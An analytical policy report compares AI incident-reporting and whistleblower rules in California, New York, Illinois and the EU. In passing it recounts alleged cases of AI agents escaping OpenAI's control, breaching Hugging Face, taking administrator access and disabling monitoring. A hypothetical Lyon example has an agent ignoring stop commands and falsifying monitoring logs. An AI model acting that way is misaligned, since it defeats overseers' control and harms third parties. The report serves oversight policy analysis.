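The figure of 80 also has weaknesses. It covers one company, and depends on how hard that company looked and what it chose to count as a loss of control. OpenAI says that since July it has made an extensive effort to understand misaligned activity and has created a framework for identifying it. A company that does this will find more cases than one that does not, so a high count could partly reflect better monitoring.

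In OpenAI's main reply to the lawsuit, spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his first point, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring, which no court has yet ruled on. OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80 in the statements quoted by the Associated Press, NPR and AFP.

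### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

In August, well before the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It wanted the law to require monitoring frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, meaning conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

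This wording would fit the three cases much better than the present definition. It covers the Hugging Face attack, probably Anthropic's breaches, and the Medicare case if the agents got past a security control. But the request, as reported, is for a duty to monitor, not to report. A reporting duty with the same wording would still miss some serious events. Agents that seized administrator-level access inside OpenAI, or disabled its monitoring, would not count unless they also threatened a third party.

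The request might serve OpenAI's commercial interests. An expert interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said it might help the company keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI has said its new safeguards required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and smaller rivals might find such costs harder to bear. The request could also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer.

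That suspicion is reasonable, though a rule can benefit a company and still be worth having. How much the suspicion matters depends on who would have to comply. If the new duty applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as several of SB 53's duties do, the smallest competitors would be exempt.

Reports that OpenAI completely reversed its position may be overstated, because accounts of its earlier opposition differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* instead describes a change of emphasis, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for harmonized rules without naming the bill. Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047.

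### How late a yearly figure can be

The intrusions also show how long an event can take to become known. The table includes the German website because journalists revealed it.

| Case | Event | Discovery by the developer | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Before 30 July | Between 21 and 30 July | 30 July |
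| Medicare portal | June | Unknown | September |
| German website | May | Unknown | Early September, by Reuters |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack quickly because it noticed the attack on its own. OpenAI says it learned of its own loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. Anthropic found its breaches after another company's incident prompted it to look.

Even the date of discovery can be uncertain. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, could not settle the date because OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. If the July attack had been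 reportable, OpenAI and the state could have disagreed by weeks about when the 15-day reporting period began.

A yearly report adds a further delay. If the Hugging Face attack had qualified, a report published on 1 January 2027 would have counted it nearly six months after it ended. The delay can be much longer if a developer discovers an incident late. Suppose agents break into a company on 1 October 2026 and their developer finds out on 1 January 2027. The developer files on time, in mid-January, but the first yearly report has already come out, so the incident would first appear in the report due in January 2028, 15 months after it happened.

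California responded to the 2026 intrusions before any aggregate report from Cal OES was due. In September, Newsom gave his agencies until 16 November to propose wider incident reporting, and Bonta sued OpenAI on the day of that deadline.

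## California's yearly report on employee disclosures

The Attorney General's office, which is suing OpenAI, must also write California's second yearly report, on warnings from employees. Under section 22757.14(d), as given in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, this report covers "reports from covered employees" made under the Labor Code's new chapter on AI whistleblowers and reviewed by the Attorney General since the preceding report. A warning is therefore not counted if it comes from someone who is not a covered employee, if it falls under a different part of the Labor Code, or if the Attorney General never reviews it.

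### Who may disclose what, and to whom

A covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines these incidents more widely than the rules for companies do. Theft of a model's weights counts even if it damages only property, whereas a company must report a theft to Cal OES only if it leads to death or injury. An engineer who guards the weights could therefore be covered because of the risk of a theft that the company would not have to report.

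Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, protects a covered employee who discloses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for companies. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. A frontier developer may not punish the employee for the disclosure or use a contract or policy to prevent it. The list of recipients does not include journalists, the public, or Cal OES. LawAI finds the omission of Cal OES unusual because companies send their incident reports there. It also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

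The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, and that a good-faith concern would not be enough, but LawAI considers the standard friendly to whistleblowers. LawAI is probably right about the standard, since an employee who misjudges a danger on reasonable grounds keeps the protection. However, the danger must be big enough to count as a catastrophic risk, so an engineer who is sure that a model could kill people, but cannot tell whether it would kill a dozen or two hundred, does not know whether the law protects a warning.

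All other employees have an older and broader right under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. According to the text on FindLaw, the section protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a company is breaking a law or regulation and reports it to a government agency, a superior or a colleague able to investigate. Because SB 53 is a state law, this right now covers breaches of it. For example, according to LawAI, an accountant or a product engineer could report that a large developer had made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, ignored its own published safety framework or failed to report a critical safety incident.

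This broader right does not cover a danger that breaks no law, however grave. It also leaves employers free to act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exception that section 1107.1 does not contain. Other laws may limit that exception, but almost any evidence about an unreleased model could be called a trade secret, so employees outside the safety team take a greater risk by disclosing it than those on the team.

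### Four disclosures of the same danger

Suppose four members of a safety team at a large frontier developer conclude in March that a model due for release in April could guide a novice through releasing a dangerous pathogen, and that the safeguards would not stop it. All four are covered employees with good evidence, but each tells someone different.

The first employee tells her manager. The law protects her, and the company may well delay the release. But her disclosure does not reach the Attorney General, so the yearly report does not count it.

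The second employee uses the company's anonymous channel, which only large frontier developers must provide. He gets a monthly update on the investigation and what the company has done. The total does not include his disclosure either.

The third employee writes to a federal agency. SB 53 does not require the agency to tell California. Her report would count only if the agency forwarded it and the Attorney General reviewed it. The law's wording seems to allow this, because it requires the Attorney General to have reviewed a report but does not require the employee to have sent it to the Attorney General.

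The fourth goes to the Attorney General and has the best chance of being counted, though it may not be. Covered employees may use the office's whistleblower hotline, but Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the office to refer calls to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation". It is unclear whether the Attorney General has "reviewed" a call that the office passes to another agency. Unlike Cal OES, which must review company filings, the Attorney General has no express duty under SB 53 to review what employees send.

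The total would probably be one report, although four specialists gave the same warning. If all four had gone to the Attorney General, the total could have been four, because the statute refers to reports from employees, not to the number of separate dangers they describe. A rise from one to four could therefore mean that there is more danger, that employees are more willing to report it, or that several members of one team reported the same concern.

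A fifth colleague, in marketing, might tell the Attorney General that the company lied about the model's safeguards. The general whistleblower law protects him, but he is not a covered employee, so his report is not counted in the total even if it leads to a lawsuit.

### What directors receive every quarter

Company boards will receive more information than the Legislature. At least once a quarter, a large frontier developer must give its officers and directors the disclosures made through its anonymous channel and its responses to them. The statute requires sharing the disclosures themselves, so a short summary might not be enough. If a disclosure accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

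By January 2027, the directors of a large developer should have received about four such updates. The public will not see this information, because SB 53 does not require the company to publish even the number of disclosures or to give that number to the state. In the example above, the board would learn of the second disclosure within three months, while legislators would read about only the fourth, in a report the next year.

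### The case for the law

LawAI counts the protection for warnings about lawful but dangerous activity as an important extension of California's whistleblower law. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, call these rights unprecedented. (Abra Ganz researches AI whistleblowing at a nonprofit, and Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, which supports insiders at AI companies.)

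The law also makes retaliation riskier for the company. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Courts can order temporary relief quickly, and an appeal does not suspend an injunction. Judges deciding on temporary relief must consider whether other employees would be frightened into silence.

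Some companies had made promises of this kind voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's commitment to let staff report noncompliance anonymously and to protect those who warn agencies of "imminent threats to public safety". It scored this part of the framework at 75 percent and asked for more detail. SB 53 supplies some of that detail and does not require a threat to be imminent. It also partly meets the requests in "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that Bommasani and colleagues report was signed by several current and former employees of frontier companies in 2024. The signatories wanted a verifiably anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and an independent organization. SB 53 provides a channel whose contents reach the board but not an independent organization, and it does not promise anonymity to those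 who report to the state.

Ganz and Koch expect the biggest benefit to be a side effect, which is that California will need people who can understand the warnings it receives, such as one about bioweapons, and test whether they are true. They report that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. The size of the team is unclear. In August 2025, the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, asked for eight positions at about $2 million a year, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the bill then also gave the office the incident reports that later went to Cal OES.

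### Reasons to keep quiet

The late amendments left contractors unprotected. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an article for the San Francisco Public Press, criticizes them for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Contractors often do the work that exposes dangers, such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Both LawAI and Ganz and Koch suggest that a full-time contractor might persuade a court that he is really an employee, but few people would want to depend on that. Outside evaluators are worse off, because a nondisclosure agreement can forbid them to warn anyone. One argument for leaving these groups out was the expense, since Bommasani and colleagues noted that developers might need additional reporting channels and legal frameworks to cover them.

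Many employees cannot tell whether they are covered. LawAI shows that the definition could include everyone who works on information security, which would be a large part of the staff, or only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. An employee may learn which reading is correct only in court, after being fired. The Attorney General will face the same question when compiling the report, and the broad reading could make the total several times higher even if the number of warnings stayed the same.

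The harm threshold also discourages people from reporting. LawAI points out that an employee who expects 49 deaths has no protected way to tell the government if no law has been broken. It adds that the definition excludes some very large harms, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out under human direction.

The fine for retaliation is small. Section 1102.5 caps it at $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns that in about ten and a half minutes. The fine is for violations of section 1102.5, so it may not apply when an employee has reported a danger that breaks no law. Other remedies can cost a company more. It may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages, according to a California Department of Industrial Relations notice on section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 lets a court award attorney's fees.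 Luskin objects that SB 53 itself does not specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, which leaves employees to argue about them in court.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI employees can be dismissed at will and could lose lucrative future payouts. For well-paid AI staff, that may be a bigger worry than lost wages. The article also criticizes OpenAI for running its whistleblower channels through the legal team, which would have to defend the company against the complaint. SB 53 requires a "reasonable" internal process but does not rule out that arrangement.

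Spouses often both work in the Bay Area's AI industry, and section 1102.5 bars an employer from punishing an employee for a relative's protected report. But that protection covers only reports of lawbreaking, and section 1107.1 has no equivalent for reports of danger. LawAI's criticism that SB 53 does not protect family members is therefore only partly right.

Employees most need anonymity when only a handful of people know about a risk, but that is also when an anonymous report is easiest to trace. If three employees tested a model's knowledge of pathogens and one of them sends an anonymous warning about it, the company can narrow the author down to three people. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an internal report, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying. A company could make this easier by opening the channel only to covered employees.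 Outside the company, the hotline's promise of confidentiality lasts only through the initial review.

The Attorney General must also exclude from the yearly report anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. In a small industry, this could remove nearly everything. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Even if the real number is several times higher, a company could infer from a line such as "one report about biological weapons, from a safety evaluator" that one of its own employees had made the report. The office may therefore prefer to publish only the number of reports.

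### What AI staff know and think of the channels

The public evidence points to distrust, but it is limited, and much of it comes from AIWI, which campaigns for better protection. In *Call on AI companies*, a summer 2025 post, AIWI reported that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, and another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. The post does not give the number of interviews. Of the six companies AIWI examined, OpenAI alone had published its whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after a public dispute over agreements that restricted what former staff could say.

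Companies have since made more information available. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* later reviewed the public channels of seven frontier companies and found wide differences in scope, protection against retaliation and the independence of those who review complaints. Because it is a review of documents, it cannot show whether employees trust the channels.

Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of frontier company employees in which every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article doesn't give the sample size. If ten people answered, and they were a random sample, the share of all staff who felt this way could be as low as 74 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With a hundred respondents, it would be at least 97 percent. But people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are unlikely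 to be a random sample. The question was also about government in general, so the answers are weak evidence of how employees view the California hotline.

AIWI, working with Coventry University, is running a better survey. It has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to describe anonymously what they worry about, which channels they know and what keeps them from speaking up. AIWI promised a report, but no results had turned up by 4 December 2026. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies.

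Research on AI engineers suggests that fear of the law's limits is only part of the problem. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, a summary of a conference paper, reports that workplace culture prevents engineers from acting on risks they recognize. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this preliminary finding, which is not specific to frontier companies.

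Employees' actions may be better evidence than their survey answers. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. So some staff are willing to speak, but through a channel that SB 53 doesn't protect or count. Most of that period fell before the law took effect, and not every case would have qualified under it. For example, one concerned a Pentagon request to Anthropic, which is not obviously a catastrophic risk.

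AIWI also followed six whistleblowers who gave their names. Three founded organizations that now work on AI accountability, one still has the same employer, and another won in court but cannot find work. Six people are too few to estimate how likely each outcome is, but an engineer thinking of speaking up may well remember the one who cannot find work. The Attorney General's total also does not count employees who resign and then warn the public, because they have not reported to the state. If they report later, it is unclear whether a former employee is still a "covered employee".

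### Reading a total of zero

If the Attorney General reports no disclosures for 2026, a company could argue that its staff saw nothing worth reporting, and a critic could argue that they were afraid to speak. Or staff may have raised their concerns with managers instead. *Call on AI companies* reports that about three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organizations. The share of all employees with concerns who start inside is probably higher, because those whose employers fixed the problem never needed to go to the regulator.

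The first explanation is hard to accept in its simplest form, because some employees responsible for safety at OpenAI must have known about the losses of control that California alleges, or about the agents that could disable monitoring. But they may not have thought that more than 50 lives were at risk, or may have seen little point in reporting what the company was about to disclose. No employee is publicly known to have told the state about these events, but if one did, the Attorney General would have good reason to keep the report confidential.

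The explanations predict different results for other figures, which someone could collect:

| Figure | Little to report | Concerns settled inside | Fear of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures through companies' anonymous channels | Few | Many | Few |
| Staff who tell an anonymous survey that they kept back a serious concern | Few | Few | Many |
| Disclosures of serious dangers to journalists | Few | Few | Possibly many |

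The number of anonymous internal disclosures would be the easiest to get, because large developers already have to collect them for their boards. A high number would make the first explanation very unlikely. A low number would be less useful, since frightened employees avoid internal channels too. Separating fear from a real lack of concerns would take a survey of staff, which would need to state how many people it invited and how many answered.

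The number of covered employees would also help, because a lack of disclosures from 40 people means less than a lack of disclosures from 4,000. Some companies may already have this number. SB 53 lets a developer inform covered employees of their rights by sending each of them a written notice every year, which all of them must acknowledge. A company that does this needs a list of who is covered, and the employees on it would then know that they are. But the developer can instead post a notice in the workplace and send equivalent notices to new and remote staff, which it could do without deciding who is covered.

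The Attorney General could also publish, from the office's own records, how many hotline calls concerned frontier developers, how many the office referred elsewhere, and how many reports came from employees who were not covered. Section 22757.14 does not forbid this, as long as the figures do not expose anyone. The number of retaliation complaints to the Labor Commissioner would also be useful, though a low number would again be ambiguous, because it could mean either that employers rarely retaliate or that few employees speak up in the first place.

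## New York, Illinois and the European Union: can the figures be added up?

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, while the European Union uses a much wider one. From 2027, a single event could lead to filings in all three states and in the European Union. Adding up the published figures would count that event several times, and the figures would not cover the same years.

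### New York

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same four kinds of incident as SB 53 and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the harm happens. A company that offers its model in New York could therefore have to report an accident in Europe to New York.

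New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, compared with 15 days in California. Under the codified version, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start either when the company determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The section does not specify which date applies if the two differ. If the earlier date applies, a company cannot gain time by delaying its determination. New York also has California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

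The office's yearly reports begin on 1 January 2028. Like the Cal OES report, they will cover the incidents the office has reviewed. But New York's office must also recommend any changes to the act that it thinks necessary, and include anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could use the last part to describe companies' confidential summaries of internal risk in general terms. The report goes to the governor and certain legislators. Section 1422 does not require the office to post it online, although the exemption from public records requests covers the companies' filings, not the report.

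New York's law also avoids a gap in California's. Both states can let companies follow equivalent federal rules instead of state ones, but New York requires companies that do so to send the office copies of their federal incident reports. The office must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered with it, so readers will know roughly how many large companies could have reported an incident.

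The RAISE Act has no section on employee disclosures. Other state laws may protect employees who speak up, but the act does not require anyone to count their warnings.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it too takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The details below come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version that may differ in places from the one he signed.

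In Illinois, a frontier developer must report an incident to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms the deadline and both recipients for the signed law. Illinois also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The California and New York texts make the ordinary reporting duty "subject to" such a rule, but the Illinois text does not, so it is harder to argue in Illinois that a call to the police replaces the report to the state.

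Illinois's emergency agency must produce its first aggregated report by 1 January 2029. The text delays safety frameworks and audits until 2028 but sets no later start for incident reporting, so the first Illinois total could cover two years of incidents and should be compared with the combined total from New York's first two reports.

Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls one of the law's distinctive features. The audit covers the section on safety frameworks, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but not the separate section on reporting them. An auditor might therefore find that a company has a poor system for detecting incidents, but would not have to check whether it had reported the ones it detected.

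Illinois's employee protections closely follow California's, with the improvement that covered employees may also take their concerns to the emergency agency that receives companies' incident reports. Employees can use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. However, Illinois does not require a yearly report on these disclosures, and neither Illinois nor New York will have a counterpart to California's second report.

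### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for powerful models and another for AI systems put to sensitive uses. Both concern a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a mirror of the legal text, gives them as:

- someone's death or serious damage to their health;
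- a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A bank's model that unlawfully rejects loan applicants because of their ethnicity could meet this definition. It would come nowhere near California's.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most advanced models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and, as appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025.

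"Without undue delay" is vague, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code's ninth commitment, signatories report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must explain the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. They must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and let users and other developers report incidents to them.

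This is far more demanding than SB 53, under which the first filing may be the only one. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Article 55 does not require the AI Office to publish totals, though, so officials in Brussels may learn much more about an incident than officials in Sacramento without the European public learning anything.

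### High-risk systems and the 2026 delay

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator in the country where the incident happened. The report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, became aware of the incident (Springlex). National authorities must then immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident (DATUREX, 2024).

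ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, has postponed the obligations for many of these systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Stand-alone systems on the market before their date have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

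The delay's effect on Article 73 itself is less clear. According to the *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new date for stand-alone systems applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the requirements for them. Article 73 is in a later chapter. On a literal reading, the duty to report might already apply to high-risk systems, even though the rules that define them do not. In practice, few providers are likely to file reports before December 2027, so policymakers could infer almost nothing about safety from a low European figure for 2026 or 2027.

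The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the provider of a high-risk system usually reports to the AI Office if it, or another company in the same undertaking, also built the general-purpose model behind the system. So do providers of high-risk systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm happened.

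The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, with a reporting template, in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). No final version had been found by 4 December 2026. Like Article 55, Article 73 does not require anyone to publish totals.

### The AI Office's whistleblower channel

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models or certain AI systems, including contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). It is broader than California's scheme, which excludes contractors. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and remain anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act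 Whistleblower Tool*).

The EU tool also covers a wider range of concerns. AIWI notes that the AI Office can assess a concern and give feedback even if it involves no breach of the law, so an engineer would not have to argue that more than 50 lives were at risk. The legal journal eucrim reports that the AI Office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Protection against retaliation came later than the tool. Confidentiality was the main safeguard until 2 August 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover reports about breaches of the AI Act.

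No statistics from the AI Office could be found as of 4 December 2026, and the tool's own page gives none. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes two other channels, one for complaints about AI systems that the office supervises and one for companies that build products on another company's model. Both require the complainant's name. A company could use the second to complain that its supplier had failed to report a serious incident, although the supplier could see the complaint while defending itself. If the office does release a single total for "reports received", readers will need to check what it includes, because it might mix anonymous warnings from insiders with commercial disputes.

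### The reporting systems compared

| Regime | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient | Aggregated report | Employee channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Cal OES; police or similar for the 24-hour notice | Yearly from January 2027 | Attorney General; anonymous internal channel at large developers; yearly report on disclosures |
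| New York | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or similar for the 24-hour notice | Yearly from January 2028 | None in the RAISE Act |
| Illinois | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency agency and Attorney General; police or similar for the 24-hour notice | Yearly, first due by 1 January 2029 | Both state bodies; anonymous internal channel at large developers; no yearly report on disclosures |
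| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | None required | AI Office tool |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most | National authority, or AI Office for some systems | None required | AI Office tool, for systems the office supervises |

### One accident in Lyon

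Suppose that in January 2028 a large frontier developer in San Francisco starts selling an agent that dispatches ambulances, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk. The agent runs on the company's frontier model, which customers in New York and Illinois also use. In March, the agent is working for the emergency service in Lyon when it ignores its operators' commands to stop and sends ambulances to the wrong addresses, and a patient dies.

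In all three American states this counts as a loss of control that caused a death, so the company files in California, New York and Illinois. If the agencies review the filings by the end of the year, the death appears in all three reports in January 2029, so adding up the figures counts one incident as three.

In the EU, the company has two duties to report to the AI Office, one as the provider of the model and one as the provider of the high-risk system. The office might accept one document for both or record two cases. It also sends the information to a national authority. If the EU published separate totals for models and systems, the sum could rise to five.

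The AI Office would probably notice two reports from the same company about the same death. The overlap would be harder to spot if a French company had built the dispatch agent on the American company's model. The French company would then report to the authority in France, which would notify the Commission, while the American company would report the model's part in the accident to the AI Office. The two reports might give different causes.

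Small changes to the story would remove the accident from some of the counts:

- If the operators had kept control and the agent had simply made a mistake, the death would still be a serious incident in the EU. In the American states it would probably not be reportable.
- If nobody had been hurt but the agent had unlawfully given callers with foreign accents a lower priority, only the EU would count it.
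- If the model had falsified its monitoring logs at the company's office and thereby shown a materially increased catastrophic risk, all three states would count it. The EU probably would not, because none of its four outcomes followed.

The real attack on Hugging Face would raise the same dispute about deception in New York and Illinois as in California. In the EU, the dispute would be about whether the harm to property was serious or whether the agents' access to data breached fundamental rights. The $1 billion threshold would be irrelevant there.

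### What can be worked out from the totals

Readers can still set limits on the true number. If C, N and I are the totals for California, New York and Illinois over the same period, and no state counts an incident twice, then the number of different incidents, U, satisfies

max(C, N, I) ≤ U ≤ C + N + I.

With totals of 4, 5 and 3, there were between 5 and 12 different incidents. The true number is probably close to 5, because the definitions match and a company that sells its model nationwide normally has to report to all three states. If it is 5, adding the totals gives 2.4 times the true number.

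The differences between the totals may be more useful than their sum. If New York counts five incidents and California four, at least one of New York's is missing from California's total. The company may not have filed it in California, Cal OES may have rejected it or not yet reviewed it, or the model may not have been subject to California's law. Readers cannot tell from anonymized totals which of these happened, but the agencies could find out by comparing their files.

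The laws make it harder than it should be to compare incident reports across states. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which seems to include agencies in other states. California and Illinois list the recipients, and the state agencies on those lists are most naturally read as their own. All three states can share reports with the federal government, so a federal agency could match them and publish one national figure, but no agency has that job.

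### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed that governments use the same basic form. Its common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria, including the date and description of the incident, the type and severity of harm, who was affected, the economic sector, and details of the system's data, model and task. Governments can adapt the framework to their own laws.

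The framework is voluntary, and no list of governments that have adopted it had been found by 4 December 2026. The clearest sign of interest comes from the EU. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* reports that the draft guidance on high-risk systems emphasizes the EU's intention to align its incident monitoring with the framework. The three American laws do not mention it. New York and Illinois adopted California's list of four items for the contents of a filing.

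With common fields, officials could match reports of the Lyon accident by date, city and harm. Analysts could also pick out all the deaths in the European reports and compare them with those in the American ones. However, the framework cannot make California collect reports of discrimination, because a form only helps with incidents that someone has to report. Matching details also will not help the public if the agencies remove them before publication. A shared case number would address double counting more directly. The company would receive the number with its first filing and repeat it in every other one. Cal OES could probably add this to its form without new legislation, because the four items in SB 53 are a minimum. New York's office can make rules on additional reporting.

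### One channel or several

Supporters of a single channel worry mainly about cost and conflicting rules. Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, reports the common criticism that state regulations create a patchwork that could stifle innovation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard", citing the 72-hour deadline. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the White House has gone further with an executive order that seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

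State rules on incident reports differ less than these complaints suggest. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a common model emerging from the three states. A company can meet all the ordinary deadlines by working to the shortest one and sending much the same short statement to each office. The differences in what the states publish, and when, cause more trouble for readers of the reports than for the companies.

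Pritzker defended state action by saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. On this view, state laws substitute for a national rule and may help bring one about. Separate reporting channels also provide some backup, because if one agency is short of staff or under political pressure, another still holds a report of the same event.

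Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, see a compromise in California's clause on equivalent federal rules. They expect it to prevent redundant work for companies and think it could serve as a template for combining state and federal oversight. But if every company switched to a federal channel that all three states accepted, New York would still receive copies and could publish a count, while the totals in California and Illinois might fall to zero. (Illinois might also refuse a federal rule that California accepts, because its text requires the federal rule to include independent audits.)

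Even a single law, such as the EU's AI Act, does not guarantee a complete count. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 of the Act requires makers of certain medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft guidance takes a similar approach to financial firms, which already report major technology failures under another law. A patient's death caused by an AI-based medical device could therefore be missing from the AI Act's figures because the manufacturer correctly reported it under medical device rules instead.

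## Telecom outages and self-driving cars: measuring incidents against activity

European telecom companies already report serious failures much as frontier AI developers now do in California, and the public gets only an anonymized yearly summary. In the United States, companies behind automated vehicles must also report crashes, but the government publishes each record with the company's name. In both systems, it is hard to judge safety from the number of incidents without knowing how much activity produced them, such as miles driven or hours of service. Statisticians call that amount of activity an exposure measure.

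### How the EU counts telecom failures

Telecom companies in the EU report significant incidents to their national authority. Early each year, the authorities send summaries of the most serious ones to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA removes the names of countries and operators and publishes the totals.

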